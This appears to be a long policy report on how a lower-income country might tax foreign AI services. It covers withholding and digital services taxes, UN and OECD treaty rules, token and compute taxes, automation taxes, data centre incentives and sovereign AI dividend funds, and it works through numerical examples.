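In the simulation, half of the workers do routine jobs alongside robots, and half do office and professional jobs alongside AI. Machines' share of the tasks rises from about half to 95% in routine work and 99% in office work. The foreign owner of the AI model charges more than the service costs to provide. This markup is the economic rent, and it equals a quarter of the value that the office half of the economy adds. It leaves the country as a licence fee and eventually reaches about 13% of annual output.

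Wossnig then introduces different taxes and compares what happens in the long run:

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI (% of output) | Foreign owner's share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
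| No special tax, most AI servers abroad | 0.0 | 69% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together, servers at home | 5.2 | 48% |

Company tax raises almost nothing because local businesses deduct the licence fee and competition removes any remaining profit above ordinary costs. The robot tax is easy to collect, but robots and servers earn only a normal return because anyone can buy similar machines. The rent, meaning profit above that normal return, comes from the model and its reputation, which the foreign company owns. A levy on sales to local customers, or a tax on the fee as it leaves the country, can reach that rent wherever the servers are. When Wossnig moved most of the servers abroad, the levy still raised 3.7% of output.

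The capital column matters because an untaxed foreign owner uses the rent to buy up local businesses, and taxing the rent leaves the owner less to spend on them.

Much of this follows from how the model defines the rent, because company tax can't reach rent that leaves as a deductible fee. Wossnig also argues against taxing computing power or tokens, the units of text that AI models process, but the simulation doesn't test either tax, since it moves servers without taxing them and contains no tokens. A 10% levy can raise 3.7% of output only if it applies to value worth 37% of output, nearly three times the rent, so most of the money comes from other AI income. The withholding tax falls on the rent alone, so a 30% rate on rent worth 13% of output raises about 4% of output.

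The company that owns the model can also avoid part of the tax by moving its contracts and invoices to a low-tax country, without moving any servers. At the tax rates in this test, revenue falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3% as the company becomes more mobile. Wossnig concludes that a levy needs rules against shifting income on paper.

Another test lets the owner offer less AI to a country that taxes it. Output then falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. If that figure were right, the country would lose more than a fifth of its output to collect well under a tenth of it in tax. Wossnig describes the size of the loss as illustrative, because the model tends to magnify lasting losses, which have to be capped to stay credible. A ministry can still treat the result as a sign that the tax could lower output, and start with a low rate.

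### Why results for Britain may not fit poorer countries

Wossnig designed the foreign-owner case with Britain in mind, and a poorer country's differences would mostly reduce the revenue. For example, far fewer of its people do office work. If the part of the economy that uses AI produced 10% of output instead of about half, the same markup would create a rent of 2.5% of output. A 30% withholding tax would then raise 0.75% of output instead of 4%, and a 10% tax would raise 0.25%.

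Low internet access also limits what these taxes could raise. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites an estimate that 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones. The paper warns that poorer countries could supply data and cheap labour while the financial returns from AI go elsewhere. But a country where few people use AI has few payments to tax, even if foreign companies automate the work they used to outsource to it.

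In the main version of the model, the AI company can spend its rent only inside the country, so it buys local businesses. A company selling to Malawi would more likely take its money out, so the warning about foreign ownership may also take a different form. When Wossnig lets the owner take all of the rent out as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but domestic investment falls too, and output is roughly 70% to 75% of its level in the main version. The model has no exchange rate, so it leaves out the familiar difficulty poorer countries have in finding dollars to pay foreign suppliers.

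The rent may also never become that large. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still making losses, and that free, downloadable models could force prices down. In the economic model, enough competition removes both the foreign owner's rent and the revenue from taxing it. The example country could still collect more tax. If the bank switched to a free AI model and kept the saving as profit, the state would collect 15 cents in company tax on each dollar saved, compared with 10 cents from the withholding tax.

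### What treaties allow and what the UN might change

Whether a country can withhold tax on an AI subscription often depends on its treaty with the seller's country, which may not be the United States even when the AI company is American. Wossnig points out that a British customer of OpenAI may have a contract with OpenAI's Irish company. Some treaties allow withholding on royalties or technical fees, so companies and tax offices argue about how to classify software payments. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that payments for standard software were not royalties under the treaties it examined, so Indian customers had no tax to withhold on them.

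Tax treaties also limit significant economic presence rules. India adopted such a rule in 2018, but a company can rely on a treaty that still requires a permanent establishment. Digital services taxes avoid this problem because governments design them as taxes on revenue, which income tax treaties don't cover. As a result, companies can't use those treaties to claim credit at home for the digital services taxes they pay.

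Tax treaties restrict the poorest countries less than richer ones. ICTD calculates that treaties cover only 11% of low-income countries' imports of services, by value, compared with 76% for lower-middle-income countries. A low-income government could therefore introduce a withholding tax on most foreign services by changing its own law, while a lower-middle-income government would need to check its treaties first and perhaps renegotiate some.

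Since 2025, governments have been negotiating a broader solution at the United Nations, consisting of a framework convention on tax cooperation and two protocols, one of them on cross-border services. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) describes the first full drafts, published in July 2026. The services protocol would let the customer's country tax service fees, insurance premiums and "automated digital services", a category that includes cloud computing. AI sold over the internet would probably fall into that category, since it requires little human work for each customer.

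The draft goes further than the UN's model treaty because it would let a country tax an automated service if the users or their data are there, even if the payment comes from somewhere else. It leaves the maximum tax rates blank. Once set, those limits would also apply to digital services taxes, but not to VAT, which the draft excludes.

The draft would let foreign companies choose to pay tax on net profit instead of gross revenue. It calls for a "reasonable allocation" of profit, which ICTD finds much vaguer than the fixed formula in the model treaty. A loss-making AI company would have reason to choose this option, since it might then owe nothing. ICTD also warns that a multinational could leave very little profit in the company that sells the service. In the example country, a low withholding tax on revenue could easily raise more than a higher one that lets companies choose to be taxed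 on profit.

The Tax Justice Network's *submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) supports covering many kinds of tax and calls for negotiators to do more work on dividing a multinational's profit among countries by formula. A formula would give companies less room to choose where their profit appears, but tax offices would need reliable figures for the whole group, and getting those is harder than counting payments from a local bank.

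The biggest unsettled question is what would happen to existing treaties. They cover more than 80% of the world's trade in services, so a protocol that applied only where no treaty exists would change little. Under the draft convention, a country could ask a treaty partner to renegotiate, and the partner would have to do so in good faith. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments supported such a duty. Speaking for the European Union at the December 2026 session in Nairobi, Ireland argued that countries should have to change existing commitments only if they explicitly accept a duty to do so, according to the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

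More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions want clauses to stop the protocols from locking countries into the present treaty system, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). Low-income countries have reason to share that concern, because they have few treaties in force and can already set their own rates, which the protocol might lower. In return, their taxes would qualify for credit abroad, so suppliers would be less likely to pass the cost on to customers.

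Negotiators plan to send final texts to the UN General Assembly in September 2027. Countries would then have to sign and ratify them, so a ministry can't count on revenue from the protocol in its next few budgets. The United States has left the talks and, as Bajpai reports, says it will reject the outcome. Sales from Ireland or another participating country could still come under the protocol, but a company could avoid it by signing contracts from California.

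Some rich countries may act on their own. *Netherlands considers tax treaty policy shift on service withholding taxes* (Ku, Kleimann and Gu, October 2026) describes a Dutch consultation on how the country's tax treaties should treat withholding taxes on services. Many multinationals run their foreign business through Dutch companies, so a change there could affect countries outside Europe.

### What the OECD and WTO rules cover

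Pillar One of the OECD's two-pillar plan would give customers' countries a share of the profits of the largest multinationals. It would cover groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, and reallocate a quarter of the profit above that margin. More than 135 countries backed the two-pillar plan in 2021, but Pillar One never took effect. It also wouldn't cover an AI company that makes losses. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have asked the OECD to plan the next steps.

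Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits in each country. If a subsidiary pays less than that, another country where the group operates can collect the difference through a top-up tax. Under an arrangement agreed in January 2026, groups with American parents are exempt from these taxes. But the country where a subsidiary earns its profit can still charge a domestic top-up tax. The example country could use one to make an American group's local subsidiary pay at least 15%, for example if it has a tax holiday. This wouldn't raise anything from the supplier in California, which reports no profit in the country.

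The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a separate rule against customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. Members first agreed to this moratorium in 1998 and have renewed it for short periods. In 2024 they extended it until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Developing countries including India and Indonesia have objected that it costs them tariff revenue as trade moves online.

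The moratorium applies only to customs duties, so a country can still charge VAT on a foreign chatbot as long as local sellers pay the same rate. Even if the moratorium ended, customs duties wouldn't easily replace a digital services tax, because customs officers would have to identify and value millions of transmissions that never pass through a port. Taxing the same sale through the seller's VAT return is far simpler.

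### American tariffs and promises not to tax

The United States objects to digital services taxes because their size thresholds mean that mainly American companies pay them. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated several countries under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. It prepared 25% tariffs, then suspended them. Canada later repealed its digital tax and Italy agreed to change its own, according to Wossnig.

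In June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that he said the tariff would override existing trade deals. He aimed his post mainly at Europe, but the threat also applied to countries elsewhere.

It isn't clear that he could do this immediately. In February the Supreme Court had struck down tariffs he imposed under an emergency-powers law. Section 301 normally requires an investigation first, which gives the targeted country some warning. But the government can run many investigations at once. In November 2026, the US trade representative's office announced findings against 14 economies over manufacturing capacity, a dispute unrelated to digital taxes (USTR, 2026).

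Some lower-income countries, including Malaysia and Cambodia, have already agreed to limits on how they tax digital companies. In trade agreements of October 2025, both promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. An ordinary VAT, applied at the same rate to every seller, is easier to defend under such a promise. A withholding tax on all foreign services may also be easier to defend than one that covers only search engines or chatbots, though the United States could still object.

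For a country that exports to America, the digital tax could cost far more than it raises. Suppose the example country sells the United States $6 billion of goods a year, mostly clothing and electronics. Its 3% digital services tax would raise $90 million. If U.S. retaliation halved those exports, and half of the lost revenue had gone to formal wages, workers would lose $1.5 billion in pay. The state would lose about $360 million in wage and consumption taxes, four times what the digital tax would raise.

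## Taxing AI use, chips and data centres

Digital services taxes and withholding taxes treat an AI company like any other foreign seller. Some politicians and researchers would rather tax AI itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American lawmakers, from a fee on the water that data centres use to a surcharge on employers who replace workers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another American proposal, which would spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and old people. Few of these ideas suit a country that buys AI from abroad and has hardly any data centres.

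### What a government could measure

AI companies often bill business customers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A token tax is usually a percentage of that bill. A compute tax instead applies to the calculations that AI chips perform (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs) or to the chips and data centres.

| What the government taxes | How it measures it | Who pays | Which country can collect |
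|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | The customer's bill | The AI company or its customer | The customer's country |
| Calculations | FLOPs, or hours of chip time | The data centre operator or AI developer | The country where the chips run |
| Chips | Their price at the border | The importer or exporter | The country they enter or leave |
| Data centres | Electricity, water or property value | The operator or owner | The country where they stand |

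When a bank in the example country uses a model that runs in Virginia, the bank's government can tax only what the bank pays for the service, while Virginia can tax the electricity used to run the model. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' power use.

Tokens are hard to count. A sceptic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that a tax office could identify one. Different companies' software divides the same sentence into tokens differently, and a sentence in Amharic usually takes more tokens than the same sentence in English. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, because the tax office only needs to know the amount billed.

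### A token tax with three stages of audit

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how a token tax might work. If an AI company bills a customer $1 and the rate is 10%, the company owes 10 cents to the country where the customer uses the model. Only final consumers would bear the tax, so a firm that buys AI to run its business would pay nothing. Small AI companies would not have to charge it.

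An AI company could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Many models also produce hidden reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and a company could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company whose computers run the model check the numbers, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
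2. If it can't confirm the count, it charges tax on the average number of tokens that this kind of model uses. The idea comes from Norway's oil taxes.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model generates its answers.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. A government that adopted the tax today would have to start with the third, which AI companies would resist because it could expose their trade secrets. The arrangement is also weaker when one company owns both the model and the computers, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on that company, which would then be checking its own tax return.

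Governments could often skip the token audit, because the invoice shows how much the bank paid, however many tokens it used. An audit would be more useful when a bill combines AI with other things, as with an office software subscription that includes an AI assistant.

### Collecting from a company with no local computers

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would help countries without AI companies or data centres, because the money would go to the country where people use the model. They are right about which country would be owed the tax, since moving a server from Virginia to Ireland would not change the example country's claim.

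The tax would be hard to collect. The proposal relies on the cloud company as auditor, but the example country has little power over a company in Virginia that has no office or assets within its borders. The country can't inspect the company's logs, and American officials don't have to do so on its behalf unless a treaty requires it. It could threaten to block the service, but a block would hurt its own firms.

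A lower-income country could require foreign AI companies to register and pay the tax, as Indonesia does for VAT, or make local banks withhold it from payments to those companies. Both methods can work without counting tokens. A token tax there would probably be a few extra percentage points of VAT on AI subscriptions, or a withholding tax that covers only AI. It would raise less than a tax on all foreign digital services and cause more arguments about what counts as AI.

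The United States might also retaliate, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, and point to the European Union, which has regulated American technology companies despite US opposition. But companies put up with European rules because they earn so much in Europe, and a group of low-income countries would have less bargaining power.

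Customers can also move the bill to another country. A multinational's branch in the example country could use AI that its London head office pays for, and the local tax office might see only a general management fee.

A tax on token sales would miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private machines without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how companies use it. A duty on imported AI servers would be simpler, but a firm could avoid it by renting servers in Singapore. Members of the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement have also promised not to charge duty on most computers and chips.

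Suppose the bank pays its Californian supplier $20 million a year and could do the same work with an open-weight model for $21 million. A 10% token tax that covered businesses would raise the supplier's price to $22 million. The bank would switch and spend $1 million more than before, and the state would collect no token tax from it.

### Why Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses

To avoid that kind of waste, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI when a household buys it and exempt the AI that a bank or clinic uses to provide its services, as long as humans remain the main consumers. They rely on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government that can tax final purchases well should not also tax what firms use in production, because this pushes firms towards more expensive methods.

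By the same reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood would leave taxes on computing and robots mainly for a much later economy, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and keep a growing share for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss whatever the AI systems kept. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which he and Lockwood say had no input into the work.

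The exemption for businesses removes most of the revenue. Suppose the example country spends 0.2% of GDP on AI, or $600 million a year, and households account for a fifth of that. In the severe case, where half of formal wages disappear and half of those lost wages go to foreign AI companies instead, AI spending rises to 5.2% of GDP.

| Revenue from a 10% tax (% of GDP) | AI spending of 0.2% of GDP | AI spending of 5.2% of GDP |
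|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Households' AI spending only | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Today, taxing all AI spending would raise $60 million, or 60 cents a person a year. Taxing only household AI spending would raise 12 cents a person. This household figure, in the second row, doesn't change in the severe case because all the extra spending comes from businesses that have replaced their clerks with AI.

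The state recovers some of the exempted amount through VAT on what businesses sell. A phone company's prices cover the cost of the AI it uses, and its customers pay VAT on those prices. But the example country's VAT misses more than half of consumption. Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on computing as a second choice where a government can't raise enough by taxing consumption, though few lower-income states have much computing to tax.

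### Objections to taxing AI

The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024) calls a tax on AI "not advisable" and warns that it could slow investment and would be hard to put into practice. It recommends stronger taxes on company profits and capital gains instead. It also says that company taxes in many developing countries already discourage automation, which could keep those countries from catching up. IMF staff did suggest taxing the carbon emissions of AI servers, according to TechSpot, but only a country with servers could collect that tax.

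ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* that a tax on AI use would hurt small firms most because large firms can absorb higher costs more easily. Irwin and colleagues would answer that their tax exempts businesses and that governments could wait until AI profits are very large. The exemption works for registered companies, but most businesses in lower-income countries are unregistered. An unregistered trader who uses a chatbot to keep her accounts would pay the tax like any other household.

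ITIF also doubts that governments need the money soon. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's level. That threshold is high because economic growth can offset a large loss of revenue. A government that had planned for revenue to rise by 6% would be in trouble if it rose by only 1%, even though revenue had not fallen.

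Korinek and Lockwood recommend applying VAT to AI, so that a chatbot is taxed like other services. Irwin and colleagues cite their work as evidence that a token tax is efficient, but the argument gives much less support to a surcharge on top of VAT, because a surcharge would push people towards things that the government taxes less.

Falling prices also make AI use hard to tax. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10. If the price drops 200-fold, to 5 cents, the tax is twenty times the price. A percentage tax stays in proportion to the price, but its revenue falls unless people use 200 times as many tokens.

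This weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing tokens instead of calculations. They say that if a developer halves the calculations needed for the same answer, a tax on calculations raises half as much, while a token tax raises the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage tax, which raises less as soon as the developer passes its savings on to customers.

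American critics also worry that customers of American AI companies would switch to foreign ones that don't pay the tax. This matters less in the example country, where nearly all suppliers are foreign and a tax based on the customer's location covers them all. The untaxed alternatives there would be open-weight models and free chatbots, since users aren't billed for them.

Taxes on computing draw even harsher criticism. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht considers such a tax about as bad as any tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, though it might make sense for someone who simply wants less AI.

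### Why a profit tax wouldn't slow automation

There may be a good economic reason to want less automation, at least in some markets. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several identical firms that each decide how many tasks to automate. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, so the firms lose some customers.

In a simple example, seven firms have 100 tasks each. A worker costs $100 a task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. The cost of converting a task to AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay, which leaves them $70 short for each task. They would have spent half of that on these firms' products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35.

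The firm that automates the task bears only a seventh of this loss, or $5, and its rivals bear the other $30. So it keeps automating until the next task would cost $65 to convert, which happens after 65 tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would take the full $35 loss into account and each stop after 35 tasks. They would all earn more, and fewer people would lose their jobs. But no firm gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when the others automated.

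In general, each firm automates this share of its tasks:

share automated = (s − τ − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per task, τ is any tax per automated task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales, N is the number of firms, and k is how steeply conversion costs rise. A profit tax doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. If the government takes 30% of profit, the firm keeps 70% whatever it chooses. A universal basic income doesn't appear either, because people receive it whether or not firms automate.

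A tax on each automated task does change how many tasks firms automate. The right rate is ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N), or $30 in this example, which reduces the number of automated tasks at each firm from 65 to 35.

That $30 is more than the $24.10 in tax the example country loses when $100 of formal pay disappears. A 10% token tax on the AI that does the same task would raise $3. The automation tax also falls on a local employer, so the government doesn't need to collect it from a supplier in California.

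But the rate depends on the numbers in the example, and the argument only works if firms sell to people like their own workers. A call centre's customers are abroad and its former staff never bought its services, so ℓ is close to zero and the model gives no reason to tax it. A tax could also lead its customers to move their contracts to another country.

Measuring automation would also be difficult. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, but a tax office that saw a bank had fewer clerks couldn't easily tell whether AI had replaced them or the bank had closed branches. A new bank that had never employed clerks might owe nothing. Employers might also hesitate to hire formally if cutting the job later could lead to a tax bill.

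A finance ministry would also have to decide whether the tax should save jobs or raise money. If the tax leads each firm to automate 35 tasks instead of 65, the government has 30 fewer tasks per firm to tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that American lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

### Which AI taxes would keep working

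The best thing to tax may change as AI improves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies in a model where production needs both thinking, which humans or AI can do, and physical capital such as chips, robots and factories.

At first, a government can reduce inequality by taxing AI services and paying everyone an equal share of the revenue. This may work better than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. Later, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income, and a tax on AI services raises little revenue. Once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots are the scarce part of production and earn nearly all the income, so taxes on them still raise revenue.

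Korinek and Lockwood would wait longer before taxing computing, mostly because they give more weight to the investment that a tax would discourage. Growiec and colleagues study who gets the income and deliberately leave out much of how people save and firms compete. Their model also has no dates, so a ministry can't use it to predict when revenue from a token tax would start to decline.

The model's long-run result is discouraging for the example country, because its tax on AI use may stop raising revenue while the chips that still generate income are in other countries. Growiec and colleagues add that when AI income goes to foreigners, incomes at home may become more equal, but only because the country is poorer overall. A government can tax chips inside its borders whoever owns them, so it has some reason to want data centres there.

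### Tax breaks for data centres

Many governments compete for data centres by taxing them less. American states exempt data centres' equipment from sales tax, and some local governments reduce their property tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025, according to Ramzanali.

India's February 2026 budget offered foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, so India can still tax those sales. If the data centre belongs to the same group as the foreign company, India will accept a taxable profit of 15% of the data centre's costs.

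Brazil's government suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment in September 2025, under a temporary decree known as Redata. In return, companies had to use clean power, reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and spend money on research in Brazil. The decree expired in February 2026, after the lower house had passed a bill to replace it but before the Senate had voted.

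Suppose the example country attracts a 100-megawatt data centre with running costs of $100 million a year. Under India's 15% rule, its taxable profit is $15 million, and a 15% company tax raises $2.3 million. An electricity tax could raise more. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes an American bill that would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The example data centre would use 876 million kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power all year, and would pay $8.8 million, or about 0.003% of GDP.

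The tax breaks could easily be worth more than that. If the chips cost $3 billion and the government waived a 10% import tax on them, it would give up $300 million, as much as the electricity tax would raise in 34 years. The company would probably want the same waiver when it replaced the chips. The state loses nothing if the company would have gone elsewhere without the waiver, but officials rarely know whether it would have when they negotiate. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may shop around for the lowest taxes.

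Even the United States wouldn't raise much by withdrawing one of its main tax breaks from data centres. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that denying data centres the right to deduct the cost of new equipment immediately would bring in $29.9 billion over ten years, or about 0.01% of American GDP a year. The sum is small partly because companies could still deduct the cost later.

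A government that wants a data centre also has to consider who pays for its power supply. If a utility builds a power line for a data centre that then uses less electricity than expected, households may have to cover the cost. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they don't use it. In a country with frequent power cuts, a rule like this could matter more to households than the $8.8 million from the electricity tax.

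## Owning a share of AI profits or receiving one from abroad

To tax a foreign AI company, a government needs help from the company, its local customers or another government, but it can have a claim on the company's profit without that help if it owns shares. If the example country owned 1% of a Californian AI company, it would have a claim on 1% of the company's worldwide profit. It could keep the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public spending.

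### How big the fund would have to be

The size depends on the yearly payment and the return after inflation:

fund ÷ GDP = (yearly payment ÷ GDP) ÷ real return

Paying everyone in the example country $10 a month costs 4% of GDP. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it has to be as large as GDP, which is $300 billion or $3,000 a person. Paying only the poorest 40% would take a fund of $120 billion.

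Existing funds spend more cautiously. Norway plans to spend about 3% of its oil fund a year, and at that rate the universal payment would require a $400 billion fund. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026) that Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves. Under that rule, the example country would need a $600 billion fund.

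A poor state has few ways to find this much capital. If the example country saved 1% of GDP a year and reinvested every return, it would take 41 years to build a fund as large as today's GDP. If GDP grew by 3% a year, the fund would take about 70 years to match it. Meanwhile, the people it was meant to help would receive nothing from it. Borrowing would be faster, but a government that pays 10% interest loses money unless its shares return more than that. The central bank's foreign reserves are also a poor source, because the country may need them to pay for imports in a crisis, when share prices are often low.

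Oil and mineral revenue built most of the big funds, and a country that still has such revenue could save part of it. Others could bargain for shares. In the earlier example, the owner of the 100-megawatt data centre wanted a $300 million waiver of import tax, and the government could ask for $300 million of shares in return. At a 4% annual return, the shares would earn $12 million a year, more than the proposed electricity tax. The government should ask for shares in the parent company, because a local subsidiary can send its profit abroad as a licence fee.

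Growiec and colleagues describe a plan that would make large companies give shares to a public fund, with contributions adjusted for their sales in the country. Suppose each company had to contribute 5% of its shares, multiplied by the fraction of its sales made in the country. A company worth $1 trillion that made 0.1% of its sales in the example country would contribute $50 million of shares, which would earn about $2 million a year. Enforcing the rule against a company with no local office would also be as hard as collecting a tax from it.

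Some advocates would give each citizen a personal stake, an idea called universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be able to sell these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. An unemployed clerk, for example, might sell hers to pay the rent. A fund that keeps the shares and pays out cash avoids this problem.

### AI shares as insurance

A much smaller fund could still be useful because AI shares may rise in value when wages fall. Suppose the example country owns $15 billion of AI shares, equal to 5% of GDP, and spends 4% of their value each year.

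| What happens | Value of the shares | Yearly payout | Yearly tax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profits soar and half of formal wages disappear | $75 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
| AI disappoints and workers keep their jobs | $3 billion | $0.1 billion | None |
| AI replaces workers, but competition keeps AI companies' profits low | $3 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.7 billion to $7.2 billion |

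The fund works as insurance should, covering about two-fifths of the lost tax in the first case and losing most of its value in the second, when the state still has its wage taxes.

The fund doesn't cover the third case, in which free models replace clerks without making any AI company rich. The tax loss is the lower figure if local employers keep all the savings as taxable profit, and the higher figure if they pass the savings on to customers.

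Share prices also already include the profits that investors expect. Even if AI transforms the economy roughly when investors expect, a state that buys shares today will earn unusually high returns only if AI profits exceed their forecasts.

A crash would be most damaging if the government had promised a fixed payment. Suppose the fund had grown to $75 billion and was paying $3 billion a year when its shares fell by 80%. If the government kept paying $3 billion, the fund would run out in the sixth year, even with a steady 4% return after the crash. If it instead paid 4% of the fund's average value over the past five years, the payment would fall gradually to $600 million. That would give recipients time to adjust, but it wouldn't replace the lost money. The crash might also cause a recession that reduced other tax revenue.

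The usual protection is to own many kinds of company. The American fund proposed by OpenAI, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI. In a model by Growiec and colleagues, income eventually moves from AI software to chips and robots, so a fund that owned only software developers could miss most of the gains.

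### What happened to Alaska's and Mongolia's dividends

Alaska began saving part of its oil royalties in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its fund now holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or roughly $110,000 each. To hold as much per person, the example country would need $11 trillion, more than 35 times its GDP.

The fund's size hasn't kept the dividend safe. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the payment to residents. After oil prices fell, the governor halved the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The state now withdraws about 5% of the fund's average value each year and divides it between dividends and public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first, although American prices had more than tripled in between.

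Mongolia promised its citizens cash from mining revenue it had not yet received. In the 2008 election, one of the two main parties offered every citizen 1 million tugriks, and the other offered 1.5 million. The country's Oyu Tolgoi copper mine didn't start exporting until 2013. To keep paying until then, the government borrowed against future mining income and used an advance from a Chinese company that was buying its coal. At their height, the payments were 21,000 tugriks a month, then about $17, for every citizen. They ended in 2012, and the government replaced them with a benefit for children.

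A government that promised an AI dividend today would repeat Mongolia's mistake, because it would be spending profits that AI companies may never make. It would be safer to promise a share of whatever the fund earns, as Alaska originally did. But Alaska's experience suggests that a later government will want that money for schools and roads, especially after other revenue falls.

### Who would receive the AI dividends proposed in 2026

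In 2026, politicians and companies in rich countries began to discuss public ownership of AI seriously. In April, OpenAI called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to them. In the passage quoted by Noema, OpenAI leaves policymakers and companies to work out how to finance the fund. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the paper deals mostly with the United States, although it says that solutions must ultimately be global.

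In June, President Trump said he was interested in the government owning shares in leading AI companies, so that the American public would become their partners. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reports that senior officials were considering how to share the proceeds. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Anthropic was not taking part. In October 2025, Anthropic had listed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among several policy ideas, without endorsing them.

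Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that would make the top AI companies hand over 50% of their shares. He argued that AI must benefit all of humanity because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge, as 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, but the bill's dividends would go to Americans. According to the same article, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that public ownership would bring the government and AI companies dangerously close. In South Korea, a senior presidential official suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI profits, which would also be paid within the country.

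None of these plans offers money to people abroad, and the American ones were far from becoming law. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in OpenAI.

Including foreigners would make a large difference. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) cites Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for the fund. If the fund could spend 4% of that a year, or $280 billion, it would pay each American about $820. Shared among everyone in the world, the same amount would come to $34 each, and the example country's people would receive $3.4 billion in total, or 1.1% of its GDP. However, companies that reinvest all their profits pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money.

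### When AI income could pay for a basic income

Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to become before a government could pay a large transfer out of the income it generates. The model treats the economy as a set of tasks. Machines do a fixed share of them and people do the rest, and AI makes the machines more productive but creates no new jobs. The government can afford the transfer if

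Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B

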